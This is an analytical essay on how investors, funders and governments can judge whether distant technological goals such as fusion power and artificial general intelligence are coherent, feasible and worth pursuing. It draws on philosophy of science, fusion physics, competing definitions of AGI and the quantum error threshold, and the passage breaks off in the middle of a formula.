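# Judging whether an ambitious technology goal is coherent before it is achieved

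## Four questions to ask of a distant technological goal

Investors, public funders and governments regularly have to make decisions about technologies that do not yet exist, years or decades before anyone can know whether they are achievable. A company may be raising money for a fusion power station, or a ministry may have to plan for computers that could do most human work. When arguing about such goals, people often confuse four questions that require different evidence: whether the goal is coherent, whether it is physically possible, whether it is feasible, and whether it is worth pursuing now.

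A goal is coherent if people can describe success without contradiction and would recognise it if it happened. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Assuming that such a program exists leads to a contradiction, so the goal of writing one is incoherent. A coherent goal may still be physically impossible. Anyone could describe and recognise a perpetual-motion machine, such as a wheel that drives a mill for ever without fuel, but it would break the law of conservation of energy. A possible goal is feasible if some known or findable route can reach it at a bearable cost and in a bearable time. Physicists have turned small numbers of bismuth atoms into gold in a particle accelerator, but this is not a feasible way of getting gold because it costs far more than the metal is worth. A feasible goal may still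 not deserve the work. An engineering firm today could surely build a faster vacuum-tube computer than any from the 1950s, but transistors have removed the reason to do so.

The vacuum-tube computer lacks what philosophers of science call pursuit-worthiness. An idea is pursuit-worthy if it deserves further work, which is a separate question from whether it is true or will succeed. People can have good reason to work on a goal before they know whether it is feasible or even physically possible, because the work is how they find out.

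### Fusion, cold fusion and transformative AI

Controlled fusion is the attempt to get usable power from the kind of reaction that heats the Sun. Light atomic nuclei release energy when they join, but they also repel each other, so the fuel must reach around 100 million degrees Celsius and stay hot and dense long enough to react. The fuel is usually two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Researchers either hold it in magnetic fields or crush a small pellet of it with lasers. They have worked on the problem since the 1950s but have not yet built a power plant. In 2022 a laser facility in California got more energy out of a pellet than the lasers had delivered to it, though much less than the lasers had drawn from the grid. Hardly anyone doubts that the goal is coherent or that fusion is physically possible, but people disagree about whether fusion power is feasible.

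In March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced fusion at room temperature in a table-top cell, a claim that became known as cold fusion. They had used a palladium electrode to pass an electric current through heavy water, in which deuterium takes the place of ordinary hydrogen. They said the cell gave off more heat than its known inputs and chemistry could explain. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the result, but most failed, and within months most physicists had dismissed the claim. The goal was coherent enough, but people disputed whether the effect was physically possible and whether it had happened at all.

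Transformative AI means artificial intelligence whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Writers often discuss it together with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Unlike fusion, AI earns money long before it reaches the goal, because customers already use it for writing, programming and research. It is hard to tell which advances lead towards the goal and which only look impressive. The goal's coherence is also in question, because writers disagree about the exact definition of AGI and so may disagree about whether it has arrived.

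### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

A physicist in 1989 who thought the Utah result almost certainly wrong could still have had good reason to spend two weeks testing it. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan gave the standard account of this difference between accepting a theory and pursuing it, and *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2025) sets out the reasoning. To accept a theory, in Laudan's sense, is to treat it "as if it were true", for example when deciding whether a drug is safe to give to a trial volunteer. To pursue a theory is to explore and develop it, and scientists often pursue theories that are plainly less believable than their rivals. Laudan wanted to explain how new theories can get started. A new theory has been tested less than the established one, so if scientists could rationally work only on theories they already accept, they would never have grounds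 to begin work on a new one.

The standards for pursuing an idea are looser in some respects than the standards for accepting it. An analogy or a rule of thumb is weak support for a belief but may be a good reason to try something. The two sets of standards also differ in kind. Physicists still study simplified models that they know to be false, such as the Ising model of magnetism, because of what they learn from them. Evidence too weak to justify belief can be enough to justify a first grant, so the grant is poor evidence that the idea works.

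Laudan's rule was to pursue whichever line of research is solving problems fastest. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, object that the rate of progress depends partly on how many people are working. General relativity flourished for about a decade after 1915, then stagnated while few physicists worked on it, and revived in the mid-1950s. By Laudan's rule, it would have looked not worth pursuing for some thirty years. Similarly, the rate of progress alone cannot show whether a slow decade in fusion reflects thin budgets or a bad idea.

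### Weighing gain against cost

A century before Laudan, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated choosing research as an economic problem. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, reads Peirce's short note of 1879 as a model for selecting research projects. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013), the model's central result is that a fixed budget does the most good when the last unit spent on each problem brings the same benefit.

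In *§23. Economy of Research* (2004), an online reprint of one of his texts, Peirce argues that as knowledge of a subject becomes fuller and more precise, each further improvement is worth less and costs more. Past some point it is not worth continuing, and some subjects may not be worth starting. A researcher with several possible studies should therefore begin with the most rewarding, continue until further work on it is no more rewarding than starting the next, and then advance both together. Peirce adds that when studies can replace one another, as rival reactor designs might, each deserves less effort than it would alone, but the group as a whole deserves more.

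Some pieces of knowledge are useful only in combination. In *§14. The Evaluation of Exactitude*, Peirce recalls a survey of the route from San Francisco to the Mission of Dolores. The surveyor had measured one part of the distance at great expense and to extreme precision but relied on a driver's guess for the rest, so the precision was wasted. A fusion programme could make the same mistake if it perfected the hot fuel and left the walls of the reactor to guesswork.

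Duerr and Fischer build their account on Peirce's. They argue that an evaluator should weigh the expected gain from an idea, which depends on how valuable and how likely its possible results are, against the cost of working on it. Anyone who uses this framework has to say what counts as a gain or a cost, who judges them, and how to compare them. Duerr and Fischer's own answer, which they call the virtue-economic account, is about scientific ideas. The gain is the prospect that an idea will turn out to have the qualities scientists prize in a theory, such as accuracy, explanatory power, coherence with other knowledge, and the capacity to suggest new work. The cost is mental effort, which is lower if the idea is simple, resembles something researchers already understand, or comes with a plan for its own development (what the philosopher Imre Lakatos called a positive heuristic).

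There is no formula for adding these up. Duerr and Fischer want a judge who is scientifically competent and impartial. In their view, the judge should test the weight given to each quality against past theories that clearly succeeded and against a wider view of what science is for, adjusting all of them until they fit together. Two careful judges may still disagree, which Duerr and Fischer consider acceptable at this stage of research.

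The account was made for theories and leaves out money, so an investor has to adapt it before using it. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer point out that a technology calls for other criteria: how useful it would be, how easy it would be to handle, and what dangers come with developing it. They define pursuing something as rational for someone if and only if doing so serves a given set of goals. The same reactor project may therefore be worth pursuing for a physics institute but not for a pension fund.

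DiMarco and Khalifa (2022), in *Sins of inquiry*, offer a rival account that starts from criticism. Their "apokritic model" treats research as a practice with norms for asking and answering questions, and a critic has a case when researchers breach one of them. These norms are obligations and prohibitions that depend on the merits and defects of the research question and on whether the scientists can answer it. Duerr and Fischer object that this gives little help when two flawed projects compete for the same money, because a prohibition can be overridden but not weighed. They also think capability is a matter of cost, so if nobody yet has the skills to tackle a question, the issue is how much it would cost to acquire them.

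The complaint is fair when a funder has to rank applications, but weaker when the task is to spot a bad one. A reviewer does not need to estimate anyone's expected gain to point out that a team has no way to answer its own question, and for distant goals such estimates are often little better than guesses.

A more radical objection, which *What Should We Do in Science?* takes from the philosophers Paul Feyerabend and Jamie Shaw, applies to both accounts. We judge promise using present knowledge, which the research may overturn, so perhaps we can tell only in hindsight what was worth pursuing. The essay replies, using fusion as an example, that an expensive experiment is justified if there is good reason to think it will show whether fusion power will be commercially useful. Nobody has to predict the answer beforehand.

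### Experiments that inform either way

Particle physicists have a stricter version of that reply, the no-lose theorem, which is an argument that they will learn something important from an experiment whatever its result. *No-Lose Theorems and the Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2024) analyses the best-known case, the search for the Higgs boson, a particle theorists proposed in the 1960s.

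The argument concerned collisions between W bosons, particles that carry the weak nuclear force. Without a Higgs boson, the calculated probability of certain collisions keeps rising with energy until it exceeds 1, which is impossible. A Higgs boson cancels the rise if it is not too heavy. In 1977 Lee, Quigg and Thacker used this to put an upper limit of about 1 TeV, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass, on the mass of the Higgs. An accelerator able to probe that range would therefore find either the Higgs or signs of something else with the same effect. The ATLAS collaboration, which runs one of the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, explained the choice similarly, saying that extra pairs of W bosons at very high energy would point to a different mechanism, while their absence would point to a Higgs below 1 TeV. Physicists found the Higgs in 2012.

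Fischer expresses the logic in a formula for the expected epistemic gain (EEG) of an experiment E with two possible outcomes, O1 and O2:

EEG(E) = Pr(O1) × EG(O1) + Pr(O2) × EG(O2)

Pr is the probability of an outcome and EG is what researchers would learn from it. Suppose that finding the particle and ruling it out are each worth 10 units of knowledge. If the machine is certain to do one or the other, the expected gain is 10 whatever the odds of a discovery, so believers and doubters could agree to build it. If ruling the particle out were worth nothing, the expected gain would be 9 for an optimist who put the odds of a discovery at 90 per cent and 1 for a sceptic who put them at 10 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and Fischer doubts that anyone can calculate real ones.

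The argument works only if researchers can run the experiment successfully with reasonable effort, its theoretical assumptions are plausible, and every outcome matters. Fischer's doubtful case is supersymmetry, a theory that predicts a partner for each known particle. Some physicists argued that the collider would either find these partners or refute the most attractive versions of the theory. It found none, but their argument rested on a disputed principle about how finely tuned nature may be, which physicists repeatedly adjusted, so the null results excluded some models and left the larger question open.

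A failed fusion device would probably resemble supersymmetry more than the Higgs, because it would count against one design and supporters of fusion could reasonably turn to another. Cold fusion was at first closer to a true no-lose case, since the apparatus was small and a confirmed result would have been momentous. But when a cell produced no heat, supporters could always reply that it had been built wrongly.

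### What a wrong answer costs

Also, not every decision-maker is seeking knowledge. An investor whose reactor fails still loses the money, even if the failure is instructive. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who revived Peirce's work on the subject, argued that sceptics consider the harm of accepting wrong hypotheses but forget the harm of rejecting right ones. How much harm either mistake does depends heavily on who makes it.

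An investor who wrongly backs a goal loses the stake and whatever the money would have earned elsewhere. This loss is limited, and paying in stages can lower it. Wrongly rejecting a goal means missing the return on a success, which may be many times the stake, though the investor can sometimes buy in later at a higher price.

A public funder who wrongly says yes takes money from other research, sometimes for a very long time. Solid-state physicists who saw their own field as underfunded criticised the Superconducting Super Collider, an American project cancelled in the 1990s. Plans for the Future Circular Collider, a possible successor to the Large Hadron Collider, span about 70 years, and Fischer warns that such a commitment would tie up resources while new questions are bound to arise. A funder who wrongly says no loses the knowledge the project would have produced, which Šešelja and colleagues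 call the "epistemic price". In the 1910s and 1920s many earth scientists thought Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift was not worth pursuing, but the idea that continents move is now basic geology. Funders would also be reasoning in a circle if they marked a project down as unlikely to get money, since they decide whether it gets any. They have to ask how it would fare if they funded it.

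A policymaker who answers yes will usually plan on the technology arriving. If a government counts on fusion electricity by a certain date and builds too few other power plants, the country may run short of power. If a government writes its laws around an imagined future AI, it may burden useful products and miss the harms of systems people already use. A government that wrongly answers no will lack the rules, trained staff or safety checks it needs when the technology arrives. Fusion plants would take years to build, which would give officials some warning. Software can spread much faster, so officials could have far less time to correct the same mistake about AI.

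## Can success be defined in advance?

An official who plans for fusion power or AGI needs to know what would count as its arrival. Examining the definition is the cheapest way to test a distant goal, because it needs no laboratory and can be done before the first grant. If the definition contains a contradiction, as that of Turing's program does, the goal cannot be achieved. If experts could study the same finished machine and still disagree about whether it meets the definition, nobody can hold a company to its promise to build one.

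### Fusion's four finish lines

Fusion looks like a goal with an exact definition, because physicists measure it in units of energy. Their usual measure is scientific gain, written Q:

Q = fusion energy released ÷ energy delivered to the fuel or target

At a Q of 1, the reactions release as much energy as the experimenters delivered. Ignition usually means that the fuel's own reactions heat it faster than it loses heat. The two are easy to confuse, and the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, reached them on different days.

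Wurzel and Hsu (2025) report in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that on 8 August 2021 the laboratory ignited the "hot spot", the small region in the crushed pellet where the reactions begin, and the burn started to spread into the surrounding fuel. This test for ignition requires that, by the moment of peak reaction, alpha particles (the helium nuclei that fusion produces) have deposited in the hot spot at least 1.4 times the energy it then contains. But the US National Academies define ignition as a fusion yield greater than the laser energy, which amounts to a Q above 1. The August shot fell short of that, and the laboratory first achieved it on 5 December 2022, with a Q of 1.5. The two definitions therefore give ignition dates sixteen months apart, even if everyone accepts the same measurements.

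There was no fusion power station on either date. A power station has to count the energy it draws from the grid. Suppose, for illustration, that a laser turns 10 per cent of its electricity into light and that a plant turns 40 per cent of the fusion energy back into electricity. For every 100 units of electricity, 10 units of light reach the target. A Q of 10 would yield 100 units of fusion energy, equal to the electricity drawn, but the plant would need a Q of 25 to replace that electricity and a higher Q to have any to sell.

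The last finish line is affordable power. It depends on what the plant costs to build, how often it breaks down and what other electricity costs, so cheaper solar panels can move the line even if the reactor doesn't change. Investors in power stations care most about this line, but it is the least exact of the four.

Even the order of the lines depends on the design. Wurzel and Hsu think laser fusion probably has to ignite before it can be commercially useful, while some magnetic designs may never need to, so a magnetic-fusion company that has not reached ignition is not necessarily behind. These differences do little harm as long as someone asks which line a company means, because physicists can measure whether it has reached any of the first three, and accountants can check the last.

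### What would count as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ more deeply, because they measure different things. The most familiar kind measures performance across tasks. Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that people can. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that such wording doesn't specify which people, which tasks, or what conditions. For example, a lawyer with a week and a library is much harder to match than one answering from memory.

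Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to improve on a yes-or-no answer with a scale called "Levels of AGI". It rates how well a system performs separately from the range of tasks it can handle. They put the leading language models of the time at the first level, "Emerging AGI". A higher level, "Competent AGI", matched what most people had meant by AGI, and no public system had reached it. A scale like this allows for partial success, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

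Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, chose them from psychology. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they adapt tests that psychologists use on people. The tests cover ten areas:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
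- retrieving them
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each area contributes up to 10 per cent of the score, and 100 per cent means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

This definition is the easiest to check, though weighting the ten areas equally is a choice. A system with full marks in nine areas but no ability to form lasting memories would score 90 per cent, and an employer might find it less useful than they would expect from that score. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. The AI researcher François Chollet would instead measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a machine that already knew everything on the test would not yet have shown much by his standard.

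Some definitions of AGI are based on economic work. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to the number of occupations, the hours worked or the wages paid, and a system could qualify by one of these measures but not another. A system might also outperform people at a job that employers still give to people because of cost, habit or law.

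Transformative AI avoids some of these problems because it is defined only by its effect on society, so nobody has to decide whether a machine is intelligent or general. But researchers can't apply the definition by testing a machine. A very capable system that its developer never released would not qualify, while many narrow systems together might. Economic historians still argue about when the industrial revolution began, so people living through a comparable change from AI may not agree that it has started.

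Aguilera Briones tested how much the choice of definition matters by judging one claim against each family of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It passed only under the performance-based definitions. It failed on the levels scale, the psychological tests and the learning-efficiency measure, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so other judges might reach different verdicts on some definitions. The claim also mixed two standards, combining the borrowed and demanding phrase "well-educated adult" with a requirement for success on only "many" tasks.

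### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a firmer definition of AGI than the one in OpenAI's charter because money depended on it. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI" technology. According to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the companies' agreement said for years that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed the year before that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

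Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it doesn't measure the same thing. A narrow system could pass a profit test by being very good at selling advertisements, and a fully general one could fail if competitors drove down the price.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025). Under a new agreement with Microsoft that month, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration OpenAI made (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 whatever the panel decided. The panel was an improvement, since each company stood to gain from a different verdict. But the agreement settled only who would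 judge, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the experts were supposed to decide.

Microsoft and OpenAI seem never to have had to apply their contractual definition of AGI. In February 2026 they said that the definition and the process for confirming AGI had not changed, but two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that its own licence, no longer exclusive, would run through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. None of the announced terms depends on anyone recognising AGI, and Willison infers that the AGI clause is no longer in force.

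Microsoft gave simplicity and predictability as the reasons for the change, and commercial motives unrelated to definitions may also have played a part. Even so, two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried a profit figure, then a panel, and finally settled on calendar dates.

### The case against AGI as a goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should give up AGI as a goal altogether. They say that talk of AGI worsens six "traps". Two of these, the goal lottery and normalised exclusion, are mainly about who chooses research goals and why. The other four bear on whether the goal is coherent.

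Some researchers describe an "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same word assume that they want the same thing. For example, a funder and a laboratory may both commit to "progress towards AGI" and not discover until the money is spent that the funder expected automated office work while the laboratory wanted a machine that learns like a child.

Another trap is "generality debt", in which researchers rely on a tool's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including handling many different tasks and coping with data that was not used in training. A system can improve in one sense without improving in another.

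The trap they call "supercharging bad science" matters most to someone judging a proposal. If nobody has specified what AGI is, it is hard to name an experimental result that would count against a claim of progress toward it. Researchers can then present almost any result, after the fact, as a step forward.

The final trap is "presuming value-neutrality". Defining intelligence partly means saying which abilities are worth having, so people with different values will choose different definitions even if they agree on all the data. Aguilera Briones makes a similar point using the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, a term that both describes and praises. On this view, more capable machines will not by themselves settle the disagreement over how to define intelligence.

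Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the obvious reply that AGI needs a better definition. They accept that the "Levels of AGI" proposal arguably avoids the illusion of consensus, and they do not rule out other attempts that avoid the traps. But they argue that people usually want AGI to be a single vision for the whole field, when the field needs many specific goals, and that the word now attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it. These are good reasons for a research community to choose other words, but they do not show that a carefully defined version of AGI is incoherent.

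Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, come closer to making that charge. They argue that human intelligence is specialised for the tasks that mattered in our evolution. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is perhaps the best chess player in history but is weak compared with a computer. A definition based on human intelligence therefore contradicts itself, they say, if it calls that intelligence "general". A definition that covers every computable task avoids the contradiction, but no system with finite resources could meet it. Hassabis has replied that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

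Goldfeder and colleagues may be right that human intelligence is not general, but their argument mostly shows that "AGI" is a poor name. Building an AI that matches a well-educated adult is a coherent goal whether or not that adult's intelligence is general.

### The claim that AGI already exists

Experts disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists, which shows that success is not easy to recognise. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that by reasonable standards today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are AGI.

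They start from the familiar definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and remove demands that no individual person meets. People make mistakes, and nobody can do everything, so a machine does not have to be perfect or universal. It also does not have to work like a brain or surpass people. The remaining requirements are breadth, meaning ability in many areas, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. Johnson, in an account for the university, describes the three tiers of evidence they use: basic literacy and ordinary conversation; expert work, such as gold-medal performance in academic olympiads; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that the best models have reached the first two and that few humans reach the third. In a 2025 Turing test, judges trying to tell people from machines by text took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent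 of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

Chen and colleagues admit that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary. They think we can recognise clear cases without one, since people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.

Philosophers raised two good objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues shift their definition of AGI. They define it by what humans can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve moving a body, Chen and colleagues reject the demand as biased towards humans. Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to everything anyone could type, would pass any test conducted by keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table might have to be larger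 than the visible universe, but Maudlin's point is that giving the right outputs isn't enough to make something intelligent.

An employer who only wants correct accounts, and doesn't care whether the machine that does them is truly intelligent, should still care whether it can handle a kind of account it has never seen. Quattrociocchi's *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, the reply Nature published in March 2026, is about this ability. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many settings, including new ones. High scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, do not establish such competence. Developers may train a system on the test questions or close copies of them, and its performance may then fall when the situation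 changes slightly.

They add that the same output can come from quite different processes. People and language models often agreed when rating the reliability of news sources. But people became less confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models tended to stay confident.

In their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that no collection of test scores proves generality, but they are less convincing on what would. They do not say how robust a system must be, or in how many new settings, so a developer could not use their standard to find out whether it had succeeded. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They discount AI solutions to open mathematical problems as mainly a fast recombination of known techniques, but AI has since proved much harder and more famous theorems. Chen and colleagues do not rely on any single test. Much of the dispute is about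 how to describe machines whose behaviour both sides can observe.

### Vague goals and incoherent goals

A person who wants to become rich has a vague goal. No particular dollar turns a poor person into a rich one, yet the goal contains no contradiction, and anyone would recognise success at a billion dollars. Chen and colleagues are right, then, that a concept can be usable without a sharp boundary. Vagueness matters when a case lies near the boundary and someone has to decide. (Scientists have even worked profitably with ideas that were inconsistent, as Niels Bohr did with his early model of the atom.)

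The term "AGI" is ambiguous as well as vague. If "rich" sometimes meant having money and sometimes meant having many friends, a better estimate of someone's bank balance would not settle whether they were rich. Definitions of AGI based on task performance, test profiles and speed of learning likewise refer to different things. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. "Ignition" is also ambiguous, but physicists can say which kind they mean. This is harder with "AGI" because investment, regulation and prestige are tied to the word itself, so people have a reason to choose the meaning that suits them.

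An AI would meet every definition here that sets a human or economic standard if it did every kind of desk work better than the best professionals, learned a new trade faster than a gifted apprentice, got full marks on the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, and had already changed the economy as much as steam power did. Maudlin might still deny that it was intelligent, but that would hardly matter for economic policy. Success in this strong sense is recognisable, so the goal is coherent. The definitions disagree about the systems that come before it, which are the ones investors and governments have to make decisions about.

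### Replacing AGI with specific goals

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing the one large goal with many specific ones. People have long proposed specific tests. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Another proposed test, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was whether a machine could enter a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Anyone could tell whether a machine had done these things, but it is less clear what else would follow if it had. Years before today's language models, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by using conversational tricks on non-expert judges.

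A specific goal makes success easier to recognise, but achieving it may not bring the benefit people wanted. The National Ignition Facility met an exact definition of ignition in 2022, but the world still had no fusion power. A funder who replaces "AGI" with a list of tests therefore also needs to ask whether passing them would bring the benefit the funder is paying for.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This is more precise, but someone must still decide which tasks are important, and this is the kind of judgement that divided people over AGI.

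The best specific goals start from a use. A hospital could ask for a system that reads a certain kind of scan at least as accurately as its radiologists, on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, and could name an outside body to check the results. A legislator worried about cyberattacks could write a rule for systems able to break into a given class of network without human help, and the rule would apply whether or not anyone called them AGI. Both would have to set their criteria before seeing the results, because a developer who can revise the criteria afterwards can always claim to have met them.

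## What theory can show about a goal nobody has reached

Once people agree on what success would look like, the next easiest evidence to get is a calculation. Theorists can sometimes prove that a goal is out of reach, or tell engineers what numbers a machine must achieve. Fusion researchers have had such numbers since 1955.

### Lawson's target for fusion

When John Lawson was a young engineer working on fusion, his colleagues were optimistic about their prospects. He wanted to work out for himself how large the task was, as Dooley (2013) recounts in *Lawson's magic formula*. He compared the energy going into hot fuel with the energy coming out. Physicists now mostly use his method to ask when the fuel can keep itself hot, which is one meaning of ignition.

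Take a cubic metre of fuel that contains n nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium. The fuel is so hot that its electrons have come loose, which makes it a plasma. Each of the n/2 deuterium nuclei can react with any of the n/2 tritium nuclei, so the number of reactions per second is:

(n/2) × (n/2) × ⟨σv⟩ = n²⟨σv⟩/4

Here ⟨σv⟩ is the reactivity, which measures how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature. Each reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV). A neutron carries 14.1 MeV straight out of the plasma, and an alpha particle passes the other 3.5 MeV, written ε_α, to the surrounding fuel. The alpha particles therefore heat the fuel at a rate of n²⟨σv⟩ε_α/4.

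The fuel also loses energy. If T is the temperature in units of energy, each nucleus and each electron has an average energy of 3T/2. There are n of each, so the plasma holds 3nT. The energy confinement time, τ, is how long the plasma would take to lose that amount at its present rate, so it loses 3nT/τ every second. The fuel keeps itself hot if the heating at least equals the loss:

n²⟨σv⟩ε_α/4 ≥ 3nT/τ

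Dividing by n and rearranging gives the condition for ignition:

nτ ≥ 12T/(⟨σv⟩ε_α)

To get a number, take a temperature of 15 keV (thousand electronvolts), or about 170 million degrees. *Thermonuclear fusion rates for tritium + deuterium using Bayesian methods* (2019), an analysis of 191 data points from five experiments, gives a reactivity of 2.707 × 10⁻²² m³/s at that temperature, with an uncertainty of about 0.3 per cent. As ε_α is 3,500 keV:

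nτ ≥ (12 × 15) / (2.707 × 10⁻²² × 3,500) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ s/m³

Multiplying by the temperature gives about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. Physicists call this quantity, density times temperature times confinement time, the triple product.

The calculation ignores the energy that the plasma radiates away, but at 15 keV this makes little difference. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, include radiation and find that the lowest triple product for ignition is 2.9 × 10²¹, at 14 keV. Below 4.3 keV, or about 50 million degrees, however, the plasma radiates more power than the alpha particles supply. Compressing the fuel further does not help, because both rates grow with the square of the density.

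Engineers can trade density against confinement time. At 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, a reasonable density for a magnetic reactor, the plasma must hold its energy for about two seconds. A pellet that flies apart in a ten-billionth of a second needs about 2 × 10³⁰ nuclei per cubic metre. Engineers cannot trade temperature in the same way, and Wurzel and Hsu advise checking the temperature behind any triple-product claim.

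### What the target left open

Lawson concluded that a reactor would need an energy gain of more than 2 to be useful. He assumed that a plant could turn a third of the energy coming out into useful form. If 1 unit of energy goes in and fusion adds 2, 3 units come out, and a third of that is just enough to replace the unit that went in.

His method gave researchers a target that does not depend on anyone's favourite machine, because it rests on the conservation of energy and on measured reaction rates. Every design that burns deuterium and tritium in thermal equilibrium has to meet it. (Some designs avoid thermal equilibrium. The derivation does not cover them, but they have difficulties of their own.)

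However, the derivation does not show how to confine a plasma. It uses τ without any account of how the energy escapes, as the textbook chapter *Lawson Criterion* points out. In 1955 nobody knew whether any machine could achieve the τ the formula required.

Confining the plasma turned out to be the hard part. The US Atomic Energy Commission reviewed the problem in a policy paper of 1965–66, later published as Bishop, Dean and Post (2011), *AEC Policy and Action Paper on Controlled Thermonuclear Research*. Without a magnetic field, the nuclei would hit the chamber wall in less than a millionth of a second. Physicists could calculate how much energy a magnetically confined plasma would lose through radiation and ordinary collisions, and they thought both losses were tolerable. They could not yet say the same of instabilities, in which the plasma's own motions disrupt the field that holds it.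 One design, the toroidal pinch, had taken up a large share of the world's fusion effort before researchers found it hopelessly unstable and dropped it. A decade after Lawson's calculation, Bishop and colleagues still accepted that long confinement "may not be achievable using present ideas".

The simple formula also set the ignition threshold too low for laser fusion. In their 2025 update, Wurzel and Hsu put the real threshold for pellets at the National Ignition Facility about three times higher, partly because only about half of the alpha particles have given up their energy by peak burn. An investor can safely use Lawson's condition to reject a design that would fall far short of it, but meeting the condition is much weaker evidence that a design would make an affordable power plant.

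### A guarantee with conditions

In quantum computing, theorists could do more than set a goal. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are so delicate that errors occur constantly. The operations that correct errors cause errors too, so it was reasonable to fear that long calculations would always fail.

In the 1990s, Aharonov and Ben-Or proved in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error* that errors need not ruin a long quantum computation if the error rate is below a certain constant. The full version of the proof, *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*, credits Knill, Laflamme and Zurek, and also Kitaev, with reaching the result independently. It is now called the threshold theorem.

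The method spreads one qubit's information over a block of several qubits, so that the machine can repair a single fault, and then encodes each of those qubits in the same way, level upon level. Suppose a block fails only if two of its parts fail. If each part fails with probability p, the block fails with a probability of about cp², where c depends on how many pairs of faults can do damage. If c is 10,000 and p is 1 in 100,000, one level of encoding cuts the failure rate to 1 in a million, a second to 1 in 100 million, and a third to 1 in a trillion. But if p starts at 2 in 10,000, with the same c, the first level raises it to 4 in 10,000 and the second to 16 in 10,000. Below the threshold, which is 1 in 10,000 in this example, engineers can make errors as rare as they like, and the number of extra qubits grows only slowly.

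Aharonov and Ben-Or estimated the threshold of their own scheme at about 1 in a million, which was very demanding, and hoped that others would find better codes. The surface code, a later design that lays qubits out in a grid, tolerates error rates of nearly 1 per cent. Its errors should shrink in proportion to

(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

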